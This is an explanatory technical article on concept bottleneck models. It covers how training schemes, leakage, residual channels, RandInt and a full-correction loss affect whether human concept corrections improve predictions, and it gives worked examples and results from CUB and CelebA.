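# Training Concept Bottleneck Models to Use Human Corrections

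## Concept bottleneck models and why they can fail to use a correction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then computes a label from those estimates. The idea is old, but the name and modern form come from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built one model to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from x-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and another to identify bird species from photographs, using concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

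Because the label depends on the concepts, a person can influence it by correcting a concept. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. This change is a correction, which most of the literature calls an intervention. Corrections are most useful where the concepts are easier to judge than the label. For example, many people who could not name a bird can tell that its wing is black.

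The design does not guarantee that the new label will be better than the old one. Some models hardly react to corrections and others get worse, and much of the difference comes from how they were trained.

### The parts of the model and the data

Each training example has an input x, a label y, and k concept values cᵢ, each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The concept encoder maps the input to k concept estimates, and the label predictor maps those estimates to a probability for each possible label. In the simplest version, each estimate is a single number pᵢ, the probability that concept i is present.

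Two losses measure the errors of the two parts. The concept loss is usually the average cross-entropy over concepts:

concept loss = −(1/k) Σᵢ [ cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The label loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the label predictor gives to the right label. For the x-ray grades, which are numbers on a scale, Koh and colleagues used squared error for both the concept loss and the label loss.

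Much of the evidence on corrections comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 attributes. The marks are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wing", for example, every crow photograph received that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts. These fall into 28 groups of related values, such as the possible wing colours. A simulated correction normally fills in a whole group at once, since a person who looks at a wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate question about each colour.

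The later paper *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) also uses an incomplete version of the task. It keeps all 200 species but only 7 of the 28 concept groups, which were chosen at random and contain 22 concepts in total.

The majority vote affects every measurement on CUB. All photographs of a species share one list of concept values, which is enough to identify the species, so a model given the full list can in principle always be right. But individual birds can differ from their species' list. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of the photographs and white ones in some. Because the vote records black for the whole species, a "correction" for a bird with white underparts supplies the wrong colour.

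### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts.

Independent training fits each part separately. The encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the label predictor learns to predict labels from the true concept values in the training data. The label predictor doesn't receive the encoder's estimates until test time.

Sequential training fits the encoder first, in the same way, and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's estimates. The label predictor can therefore adapt to the encoder's systematic errors.

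Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is a positive number that the builder chooses. A large λ holds the estimates close to the true concepts. A small λ lets the encoder bend them towards whatever helps the label, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning.

### How to make a correction

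The procedure depends on what the encoder passes to the label predictor. If it passes probabilities, the person's answer replaces the predicted probability, so 0.3, for example, becomes 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

Many CBMs pass logits instead. A logit is the unbounded score that a sigmoid function converts into a probability, and networks often train more easily on logits. No finite logit corresponds to certainty, so some finite value has to represent the person's answer. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's logits over the training set for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) used +5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007. Both choices are somewhat arbitrary, and Koh and colleagues suspected that theirs reduced the benefit of corrections.

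A concept embedding model (CEM) works differently. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two learned vectors, typically of 16 numbers each: vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent". The network computes both from the input, and a small scoring function reads the pair and outputs the probability pᵢ. The label predictor then receives a mixture of the two:

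vᵢ = pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻

Suppose the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, but a person knows that the concept is present. The correction sets pᵢ to 1, so the label predictor receives vᵢ⁺ alone instead of 0.1 vᵢ⁺ + 0.9 vᵢ⁻. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so each can carry details of the bird beyond whether the concept is present, and the details in vᵢ⁺ remain after the correction.

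The 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues writes corrections to both kinds of model in one formula. Let μᵢ be 1 if the person corrects concept i and 0 otherwise. Then

qᵢ = μᵢ cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) pᵢ

vᵢ = qᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − qᵢ) vᵢ⁻

Here qᵢ is the true value if the concept has been corrected, and the model's own estimate otherwise. A plain CBM on probabilities is the special case where vᵢ⁺ = 1 and vᵢ⁻ = 0, so vᵢ = qᵢ. A logit model uses the same mask, except that an uncorrected concept keeps its own logit and a corrected one takes the high or low stand-in.

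### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers seldom have people on hand for thousands of test images, so they let the dataset's true values stand in for a person's answers. An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the number or share of concepts corrected in this way. Its left end is the uncorrected accuracy. The climb from there is the model's receptiveness, and the right end gives the accuracy when every concept has its true value. A flat curve means that the model makes no use of corrections, and a falling one means that they do damage. (Some papers plot error, which turns the picture upside down.)

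The curve depends on the order in which concepts are corrected as well as on the model. On CUB, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they began with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. When they corrected whole groups of concepts at a time, they needed 11 and 7 of the 28 groups, respectively. A rule for choosing the next concept is called an intervention policy, and two curves are comparable only if they use the same policy.

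The other is the treatment of concepts that the image does not show. Koh and colleagues set these to 0, which marks them as absent. This can be false, since a black tern still has black wings when its wing is out of sight. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on CUB images for which the model already had every concept right. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. If accuracy falls as concepts are corrected, there is therefore reason to check the evaluation code before attributing the fall to the model.

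### What a representation can carry besides its concept

A concept set is incomplete when the true values of all its concepts do not determine the label. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) write this as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the label Y remains once every concept in C is known. In the 22-concept version of CUB, two species that differ only in the omitted concept groups have identical concept lists.

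A model can still distinguish such species if information reaches the label predictor by another route. Leakage is information in a concept's representation, or beside it, that goes beyond the concept's true value. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the label. In the first, the representation of "black wing" reveals more about another concept, such as beak shape, than knowing that the wing is black would. In the second, it reveals more about the species. Even a single probability can leak the label. If the encoder outputs 0.6 for one black-winged species and 0.9 for another, the label predictor can use the unrounded values to distinguish the two species, although both values round to "present".

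Some designs deliberately include such a route, called a residual channel. It is a set of extra unlabelled units that carry information from the input to the label predictor alongside the concepts. A CBM with these units is usually called a Hybrid CBM, and correcting a concept does not change them.

### How a true value can produce a wrong label

In sequential and joint training, the label predictor learns only from the encoder's outputs, which are soft and partly wrong, and never receives a value from a person. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the uneven effect of corrections to ordinary training, which neither exposes a model to corrections nor rewards it for predicting correctly after them. Two separate problems can result, and a linear label predictor is enough to show both.

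For such a predictor working on probabilities, as Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, note, correcting concept i moves the label scores by

(cᵢ − pᵢ) × wᵢ

where wᵢ holds the weights of that concept. The first factor is the encoder's error. The second is a product of training, which fitted it to the encoder's outputs and not to clean zeros and ones.

The two black-winged species from above give a first example, with an output of 0.6 for species A and 0.9 for species B. A label predictor that computes the score 7.5 − 10p, where p is the output, and answers A when the score is positive gets both right, with scores of +1.5 and −1.5. When a person correctly confirms that a bird of species A has black wings, the output goes from 0.6 to 1. The score changes by (1 − 0.6) × (−10) = −4, which brings it to −2.5, so the model now answers B. This happens because the model could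 tell the species apart only by the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, and the correction removed that difference.

The second failure needs no leakage at all. Let label A apply when concept 1 is present and concept 2 absent, and label B in every other case. Let the encoder be underconfident, with an output of 0.4 for anything present and 0.1 for anything absent. The score 20p₁ − 20p₂ − 3 then sorts all four combinations correctly. Consider an input with both concepts, whose true label is B:

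| Concepts corrected | p₁ | p₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | −3 | B, right |
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0.4 | +9 | A, wrong |
| Concepts 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | B, right |

This label predictor is right for all four combinations, both on the encoder's outputs and on the true values. It fails when one value is on a person's scale and the other is still on the encoder's. Under a logistic label loss, the first correction raises the loss on this input from about 0.05 to 9.0. Verghese and colleagues call such an increase, averaged over the data, intervention harm. A builder who checks only the two ends of an intervention curve can therefore miss a dip in the middle.

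### What Koh and colleagues found

The 2020 experiments already showed most of the pattern. On the knee x-rays, with ten concepts and grades from 0 to 3, the root mean square error before any correction was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models. Correcting only two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Once all ten concepts had their true values, the independent model went from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. Koh and colleagues explained that its label predictor had trained on true concept values, so uncorrected estimates were unlike its training data. The other two label predictors had trained on estimates, so the corrected values were unlike what they had trained on.

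They also trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ lowered from 1 to 0.01, so that training gave far more weight to the label than to the concepts. Replacing its concept estimates with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer instead of a small three-layer network, although accuracy before correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this.

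On CUB, the joint model using logits had the lowest uncorrected error of the bottleneck models, at 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. Corrections helped the independent model most. When Koh and colleagues connected the joint model's label predictor to probabilities instead of logits, the model responded better to corrections, but its uncorrected error rose to 22.4%.

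Later experiments mostly gave similar results. Shin and colleagues also found corrections most effective under independent training. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert-labeled concepts, corrections increased the error of their sequential and joint models under every policy they tried. They suspected that there were too few concepts and that leakage had supplied the missing information.

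Residual channels cause a different problem. The 2022 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reports that Hybrid CBMs were highly accurate without corrections on CUB and a celebrity-face task, but that corrections barely changed their accuracy. The label predictor could get the same information from the residual channel and leave the concepts largely unused.

An incomplete concept list makes these problems worse. In Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments on the 22-concept version of CUB, several leaky models did not improve at all when concepts were corrected, including joint CBMs on logits, Hybrid CBMs with a large residual channel, and CEMs trained without RandInt, which randomly substitutes true concept values during training. With the full 112 concepts, the same kinds of model did improve, though the CEMs without RandInt gained very little. Good results on complete CUB are therefore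 weak evidence about how a model will respond to corrections when its concept list is incomplete, as most real lists are.

### The price of training on true concepts

Independent training looks like the obvious remedy, since its label predictor learns from exactly the values that a person would supply. Espinosa Zarlenga describes it as the limiting case of the full-correction loss, the label loss computed after every concept has its true value. The cost appears when nobody corrects anything. The 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives these uncorrected accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

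| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | Incomplete CUB, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 60.25 | 44.82 |
| Sequential CBM | 53.41 | 40.00 |
| Joint CBM on probabilities | 74.95 | 59.73 |
| Joint CBM on logits | 78.16 | 68.42 |
| CEM (with RandInt) | 79.00 | 75.52 |

On the complete task, the penalty depends heavily on the set-up. Koh and colleagues used a different image network and training recipe and found a gap of only about four percentage points between independent and joint training, compared with 15 to 18 in the table. On the incomplete task, the independent model trails the CEM by more than 30 points. The comparison with the joint model on logits is less certain there, because that model's accuracy varied by about eight points from run to run.

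On the knee x-rays, the sequential model started ahead of the independent one and level with the joint one. On CUB, it does no better than the independent model in either study, although its label predictor could adapt to the encoder's outputs. This suggests that the mismatch between true and estimated concepts accounts for little of the lost accuracy on the bird task. In both schemes, the label loss never reaches the encoder, so the encoder isn't trained to pass on anything about the species beyond the listed concepts. When those concepts are too few, the label predictor doesn't receive the other information it needs from the photograph.

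Correcting concepts cannot restore information that the concept set leaves out. In synthetic data where Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts, the error was still around 13% after they had corrected all the others. With no concepts hidden, it fell to zero. On incomplete CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent CBM with a Hybrid CBM that had 500 residual units. Before any corrections, the independent model's accuracy was 47.61% and the Hybrid model's was 73.31%. After several corrections, the Hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected. This Hybrid model was trained with the full-correction loss added to its objective. A model of the same design trained without that loss was one of those whose accuracy did not rise as concepts were corrected.

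## Replacing predicted concepts at random during training

The most direct way to prepare a model for corrections is to make some during training. RandInt does this by replacing a random selection of the model's concept estimates at every training step with their true values, which are already in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it in 2022 together with the concept embedding model (CEM), and it is still used for CEMs and their descendants. For example, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) applies it to a CEM that divides concepts into sub-concepts.

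### The training step

For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder computes the vectors vᵢ⁺ and vᵢ⁻ and the probability pᵢ for every concept.
2. A random draw sets the mask μᵢ to 1 with probability p_int and to 0 otherwise, separately for each concept. The usual value of p_int is 0.25.
3. Wherever μᵢ is 1, the true value cᵢ takes the place of pᵢ in the mixture.
4. The label predictor reads the mixtures, and the label loss measures its error.
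5. The concept loss measures the error of the original estimates pᵢ, whether or not the mask selected them.
6. Backpropagation computes the gradients of label loss + λ × concept loss, and the optimiser updates the weights.

The vector that reaches the label predictor is therefore

vᵢ = cᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − cᵢ) vᵢ⁻ with probability p_int

vᵢ = pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻ with probability 1 − p_int

Random replacement uses the ordinary correction formula with a random mask. New masks are drawn on each pass through the data, so the same photograph appears with different concepts replaced. After training, only a person's corrections replace predicted concepts. Applying the mask adds one multiplication, which does not noticeably lengthen training.

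### Where the gradients go

Let g be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the mixed vector vᵢ, and let qᵢ be the mixing weight, which is either pᵢ or cᵢ. By the chain rule,

gradient for vᵢ⁺ = qᵢ g

gradient for vᵢ⁻ = (1 − qᵢ) g

If the mask does not replace the predicted concept, each vector receives a share of g proportional to its weight in the mixture. The label loss also changes pᵢ, because pᵢ affects the mixture.

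If the mask selects the concept, qᵢ is exactly 1 or 0. The vector that matches the true value receives all of g and the other vector receives none. Nor does pᵢ, which no longer has any effect on the label. The concept loss works as before. It depends on pᵢ, which the scoring function computes from both vectors, so it updates both. (The two vectors come from separate final layers on top of a shared image network. A label-loss update to the shared part can still shift both of them indirectly.)

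Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. A network trained with dropout behaves roughly like an average over many smaller networks, one for each set of units left on. RandInt likewise trains a family of models with shared weights, one for each possible mask. With 22 concepts, there are 2²² (about 4.2 million) masks. In each model, some concept vectors learn from both losses and others from the concept loss alone.

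Unlike dropout, which removes information and so makes a network less dependent on any single unit, RandInt replaces an estimate with correct information. In a CEM, the label predictor can therefore lower its loss by relying more on the concept.

### One concept by hand

Suppose a concept is present, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The concept's two vectors are v⁺ = (1, 2) and v⁻ = (2, 1). The label predictor subtracts the second coordinate of the mixture from the first and predicts label A if the result is positive and label B otherwise. The true label is A, and the label loss is logistic.

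| | Estimate kept | Estimate replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on v⁺ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mixed vector | (1.9, 1.1) | (1, 2) |
| Score | +0.8 | −1 |
| Answer | A, right | B, wrong |
| Label loss | 0.37 | 1.31 |
| Update to v⁺, as a multiple of (1, −1) | 0.031 | 0.731 |
| Update to v⁻, as a multiple of (1, −1) | 0.279 | 0 |

The model predicts the right label without help, but correcting the concept to its true value would make the prediction wrong. Ordinary training does little to fix this because the loss is already small and nine tenths of the update goes to v⁻, the vector for the concept being absent, even though the bird has it. The label loss even pushes the concept's probability further down, away from the truth, because v⁻ currently supports label A better.

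When the mask selects the concept, the hidden fault produces a large loss, and the update to v⁺ is about 24 times as big. With a step size of 1 (far larger than in practice) and everything else held fixed, v⁺ would move to about (1.73, 1.27). The score after a correction would then be +0.46, and the answer would be A. The same step without replacement would leave that score at −0.94.

### Which states the training covers

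RandInt has no separate loss for the uncorrected model or the fully corrected one. It trains on whatever states the mask produces, so it matters which states those are.

If the mask replaces each of 22 concepts independently with probability 0.25, it replaces 5.5 on average, and between 2 and 9 in about 96% of draws. It replaces none in about 0.18% of draws. Incomplete CUB has about 4,800 training photographs after a fifth are set aside for validation, so in each pass roughly nine are processed exactly as they would be at test time without corrections. The mask effectively never replaces all 22 concepts, since the probability is about 6 in 10¹⁴.

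The probabilities change a good deal with the number of items in the mask. The table below gives them at 0.25 for the bird tasks and for CelebA, a six-concept task on photographs of celebrities' faces. On CUB, the mask can cover single concepts or whole groups of concepts.

| Items in the mask | Average replaced | Probability of none | Probability of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 concepts (CelebA) | 1.5 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
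| 7 groups (incomplete CUB) | 1.75 | 0.13 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 22 concepts (incomplete CUB) | 5.5 | 0.0018 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 28 groups (complete CUB) | 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 112 concepts (complete CUB) | 28 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

It may seem odd that a model should work at both ends of the intervention curve when training hardly ever visits either. One reason is that the label predictor in the CUB and CelebA experiments is a single linear layer. If Wᵢ stands for its weights on concept i, then correcting that concept changes the label scores by

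(cᵢ − pᵢ) Wᵢ (vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻)

whatever the state of the other concepts. Masks that replace five or six concepts at a time can therefore train all 22 of these changes, and the changes simply add up when a person makes more corrections. A label predictor with several layers has no such guarantee, and there the untrained ends deserve more suspicion.

RandInt does give good coverage of cases where only some concepts are corrected. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept without its correlates can produce a combination that the label predictor was never trained on, even when the concept set is complete. In the earlier two-concept example, the model failed only when concept 1 had its true value and concept 2 did not. A mask with a probability of 0.25 produces that state in 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of draws, so the failure would show up in the training loss.

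### Results on CUB and CelebA

The 2022 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the complete version of CUB and a deliberately incomplete CelebA task. For CelebA, they took eight yes-or-no attributes of each face and used the 256 possible combinations as labels. They supplied only six of the attributes as concepts, so knowing all six correctly still leaves four possible labels. They trained each model five times, with a RandInt probability of 0.25 for the CEM.

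Before any correction, the mean accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 73.41 | 26.80 |
| Joint CBM on probabilities | 72.98 | 25.07 |
| Hybrid CBM | 70.70 | 30.24 |
| CEM with RandInt | 77.11 | 30.63 |

So a model trained on partly corrected concepts can still have high accuracy without corrections. But the table cannot show how much RandInt itself reduces that accuracy, because the models also differ in design.

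Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs with and without RandInt, then corrected randomly chosen concepts at test time. They plotted the results but did not tabulate them. On both tasks, the CEMs trained with RandInt responded much more to corrections. On CelebA, they also overtook the scalar models once a large share of the concepts was corrected. This agrees with Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments on CUB, where CEMs trained without RandInt hardly responded to corrections.

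Exact figures for CEMs with RandInt are available from the 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which used the same probability and again corrected concepts in random order. These are the label accuracies in per cent:

| Share of groups corrected | CUB | Incomplete CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.00 | 75.52 | 31.04 |
| 25% | 84.08 | 77.83 | 33.27 |
| 50% | 89.66 | 82.32 | 38.82 |
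| 75% | 93.95 | 86.93 | 41.59 |
| 100% | 96.75 | 91.47 | 48.10 |

Accuracy keeps rising through the last correction, well past the number of concepts commonly replaced in training. On incomplete CUB, the last quarter of the corrections adds 4.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the first quarter.

When every concept is correct, an independent CBM reaches 98.97% on complete CUB, slightly better than the CEM, but only 69.54% on incomplete CUB. The CEM does better there because its vectors contain extra details, which RandInt trains the label predictor to use together with the true values.

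### Scalar models and residual channels

RandInt is much less effective outside the CEM. In the 2022 experiments, adding it to scalar CBMs at the same probability slightly improved performance under correction on complete CUB but worsened the response to corrections on CelebA.

The gradients may explain why. In a scalar model, the replacement is a fixed number, such as 1, so no gradient from the label loss reaches the encoder through it. In a CEM, the label loss can still improve the vector that the correction selects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that RandInt therefore acts on scalar models much like dropout. If the concept set is incomplete, each replacement removes any label information that has leaked into the concept's predicted value, and the label predictor may learn to rely less on that concept. If the set is complete, this matters less, and the result should resemble independent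 training as the replacement probability approaches 1.

Even with RandInt, Hybrid CBMs remained far less receptive to corrections than CEMs. To match the size of the CEM, the Hybrid model on complete CUB had 1,680 residual units beside its 112 concepts. RandInt never replaces these units, so the label predictor can always rely on them. Channel size also appears to matter in newer designs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares residual channels of 20 and 500 units and reports that size strongly affects the response to corrections when training includes no loss on corrected concepts.

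For a model with a large residual channel, the full-correction loss is a better choice than RandInt alone. This loss made Espinosa Zarlenga's large Hybrid CBM receptive to corrections.

### Choosing the probability and the mask

The evidence for 0.25 comes mainly from one test. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on complete CUB with a range of probabilities and measured them on validation data. Higher values slightly reduced accuracy without corrections and greatly improved the response to corrections, but the improvement levelled off at around 0.25. Probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors, use 0.5, as their designers recommend. Nothing suggests that 0.25 is best in general, so a builder with a different concept set should try several values.

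The benefit also depends on the rest of the training objective. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tested RandInt with a probability of 0.25 on MixCEM, a CEM variant whose training already includes a loss that makes it receptive to corrections. RandInt generally helped on inputs similar to the training data, but much less than it had helped CEMs.

Whether to replace concepts separately or in groups deserves as much attention as the probability of replacing them. The original formula draws each concept separately, although people usually correct a whole group on CUB. A separate draw can set "black wing" to its true value and leave "brown wing" at a mistaken 0.7, which no group correction would do. CUB groups contain four concepts on average. With a replacement probability of 0.25, separate draws supply all the true values for a group of four only once in 256 times, while drawing the whole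 group supplies them one time in four. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues drew whole groups with this probability when they designed IntCEM in 2023, so that training would imitate the corrections made at test time.

Training can also use a fixed number of corrections. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly selects a set number of concepts to correct, repeats the draw several times for each example and averages the losses. This directly controls how many corrections the model trains with, but each draw needs a separate pass through the label predictor.

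A bad setting is usually visible on a validation intervention curve, drawn with the random masks switched off and with corrections in the units that people will use:

- If uncorrected accuracy is good but the curve is flat, the probability may be too low, or the label predictor may be getting its information from a residual channel.
- If uncorrected accuracy is clearly below that of the same model trained without RandInt, the probability is probably too high. At a probability of 1, the label predictor would never train on an estimate at all.
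- If accuracy dips after the first few corrections, the mask may not match the way people correct. A mask over single concepts is the first thing to check where corrections come in groups.
- If a scalar model gets worse under correction after RandInt is added, the concept set is probably incomplete, and changing the probability is unlikely to cure it.

The area under the whole curve is a better basis for choosing the probability than uncorrected accuracy, which tends to favour low values.

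### Equal penalties and equal chances

In their 2023 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues name two weaknesses of RandInt.

One weakness of RandInt is that it penalises an error after nine replacements the same as an error after two, so the objective doesn't reward the model for doing better after more corrections. Long runs of corrections are also sampled so rarely that they contribute almost nothing to the average loss. One comparison suggests that this weakness matters. A version of IntCEM that also picked concepts at random, but penalised errors more heavily after further corrections, reached 88.46% on complete CUB with a quarter of the groups corrected, compared with 84.08% for the CEM with RandInt. The heavier penalty may not explain the whole gap, because that version also replaced more concepts in each step and computed the label loss twice.

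RandInt's other weakness is that it treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected. People are more likely to correct concepts that look wrong or that an intervention policy selects. A random mask mostly selects concepts that the model already has right. On a version of CUB with 28 concepts, for example, a CEM predicted 95.47% of concept values correctly on test images. At that rate, a mask with a probability of 0.25 replaces seven concepts on average, and only about 0.3 of them are mistakes. The other replacements still train the label predictor on exact zeros and ones, but they provide little training on the large changes that occur when a person corrects a confident error.

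## Penalising errors made after every concept is corrected

RandInt almost never replaces all of an example's concepts at once, so the right-hand end of the intervention curve gets almost no direct training. The full-correction loss trains that end directly. At every step, the training code sets all concepts to their true values, runs the label predictor a second time and penalises any remaining error.

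In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga proposed adding this penalty to the objective of any CBM. MixCEM already used a similar term, but one that depends on how that model divides its representations. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage, and that the new loss can make it harmless. Most earlier work treats leakage as a defect to remove, and other researchers have instead improved corrections by removing the extra information from the concepts.

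### The loss and what it costs

Let f(y | x, c) be the probability that the label predictor gives to the right label y when every concept of input x has its true value. The full-correction loss is

L_int = average over training examples of −log f(y | x, c)

and the model minimises

label loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × L_int

where the builder chooses the weight λ_int. In a plain CBM, the second pass through the label predictor starts from the list of true concept values. In a CEM, it starts from vᵢ⁺ for every concept that is present and vᵢ⁻ for every concept that is absent. In a Hybrid CBM, the true values replace the concept units, and the residual units keep the values that the encoder gave them.

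The image network, which does most of the computing, still runs only once per example because corrections happen after it. Adding the loss to a CEM raised total training time by 10%, without much work on the code. To set the loss's weight, Espinosa Zarlenga tried 0, 1, 5 and 10 and kept the value with the largest area under the validation intervention curve. On incomplete CUB, this was 5 for Hybrid CBMs and CEMs and 10 for most other models. Since 10 was the largest value tried, the best weight for those models may be higher.

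In the earlier example of two black-winged species, the ordinary label loss is only 0.20 for each bird, because the label predictor separates the encoder's output of 0.6 for species A from its output of 0.9 for species B. Once a correction sets the output to 1, both birds get a score of −2.5, so the label predictor classifies both as species B. The loss is then 2.58 for A and 0.08 for B. The extra term, L_int, is the average of the two, 1.33, which ordinary training never computes.

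A model with only this one concept value cannot reduce L_int below ln 2, or about 0.69, because both species have the same value after the correction and the label predictor can do no better than give each a probability of one half. If the model also has a residual unit that outputs +1 for A and −1 for B, the label predictor can still separate the species after the correction, and L_int can fall almost to zero. Minimising L_int therefore encourages the encoder to put the missing information where a correction does not overwrite it.

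### Independent training and RandInt as relatives of the loss

As λ_int grows, the label predictor depends less on the encoder's estimates, and in the limit it learns from true concept values alone. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats independent training as the limit of the loss as λ_int goes to infinity.

For a plain CBM, the match with independent training is exact only for the label predictor. True concept values pass no gradient back to the encoder, so L_int doesn't affect the encoder at any weight. The ordinary label loss still does, unlike in independent training. In a CEM or a Hybrid CBM, L_int reaches the encoder through the selected vectors or the residual units, respectively. Even a very large weight would not turn such a model into an independent CBM, because these vectors or units would still carry extra information to the label predictor.

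Espinosa Zarlenga also describes RandInt as approximating L_int "in expectation". With a linear label predictor, it is possible to work out what that means. Averaged over the random masks, the label scores for an example are

(1 − p_int) × uncorrected scores + p_int × fully corrected scores

At the usual probability of 0.25, the average scores lie a quarter of the way from no correction to full correction. But the loss is not linear in the scores, so RandInt only loosely approximates minimising the same mixture of the losses with no correction and with full correction.

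L_int may have helped large Hybrid CBMs so much more than RandInt did because it puts more emphasis on errors made after full correction. Espinosa Zarlenga used a weight of 5 for these models, so an error after full correction counts five times as much as an error before any correction, whereas RandInt leaves three quarters of the model's own estimates in place.

### Two conditions for harmless leakage

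Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it satisfies two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Both use mutual information, where I(A; B | C) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A once C is known.

Suppose that the representation Ĉᵢ of each concept divides into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the residual parts together, X for the input and Y for the label, and let the subscript −i mean "every concept except i". The conditions are

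sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residual parts contain all the information in the image about the label that the true concepts don't provide. For instance, if the concept list omits beak shape, and beak shape helps identify the species, the residual parts must encode it.

Localisation means that everything concept i contributes to the label is in the part that a correction changes. A Hybrid CBM breaks this condition if its residual units also encode "black wing". The concept unit then gives the label predictor no information beyond what the residual units provide, so the left-hand side is zero and the label predictor can ignore a correction without increasing its loss.

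The two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, describe the representation but not how the label predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore presents them as necessary for a model to be both accurate and receptive, without claiming they are enough. Verghese and colleagues later proved that a true correction can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

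### Why minimising the loss maximises sufficiency

The link between L_int and sufficiency is a short proof. Let Z be everything the label predictor receives after a full correction.

1. For a fixed encoder, the average cross-entropy equals H(Y | Z) plus a second term. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. The second term measures how far the label predictor's probabilities are from the true ones given Z.
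2. Assume that the label predictor is well specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true probabilities. The best label predictor then reduces the second term to zero and leaves a loss of H(Y | Z).
3. Assume that corrections are localised, so that Z carries the same information as the true concepts C together with a residual R. Then H(Y | Z) = H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
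4. H(Y | C) depends only on the data. The encoder that minimises the loss is therefore the one that maximises I(Y; R | C).
5. The encoder computes R from the image, so I(Y; R | C) can never exceed I(Y; X | C). Sufficiency holds when it reaches that ceiling.

The two-species example fits the formula. H(Y | C) is 0.69 nats because the concept does not distinguish the birds. A residual unit that distinguishes them supplies 0.69 nats of information and reduces the loss to zero.

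The assumptions need more scrutiny than the algebra. The second step is optimistic for a linear label predictor that must separate 200 species. The third holds by construction in a Hybrid CBM, where a correction changes only one unit, but in a CEM it requires the selected vectors to reveal which concepts are present. A model that "maximises" the quantity also need not reach its ceiling, because a plain CBM has no residual part and can achieve at most zero.

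The proof also concerns the whole population of images, while training uses a sample. Residual units can memorise the training labels, which makes L_int small during training without reducing it on new images. Espinosa Zarlenga guarded against this on SUN Attributes, a dataset with 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, by training some models with 75% of their residual units switched off at random. The label predictor then had to rely on the concepts.

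### Why localisation might follow

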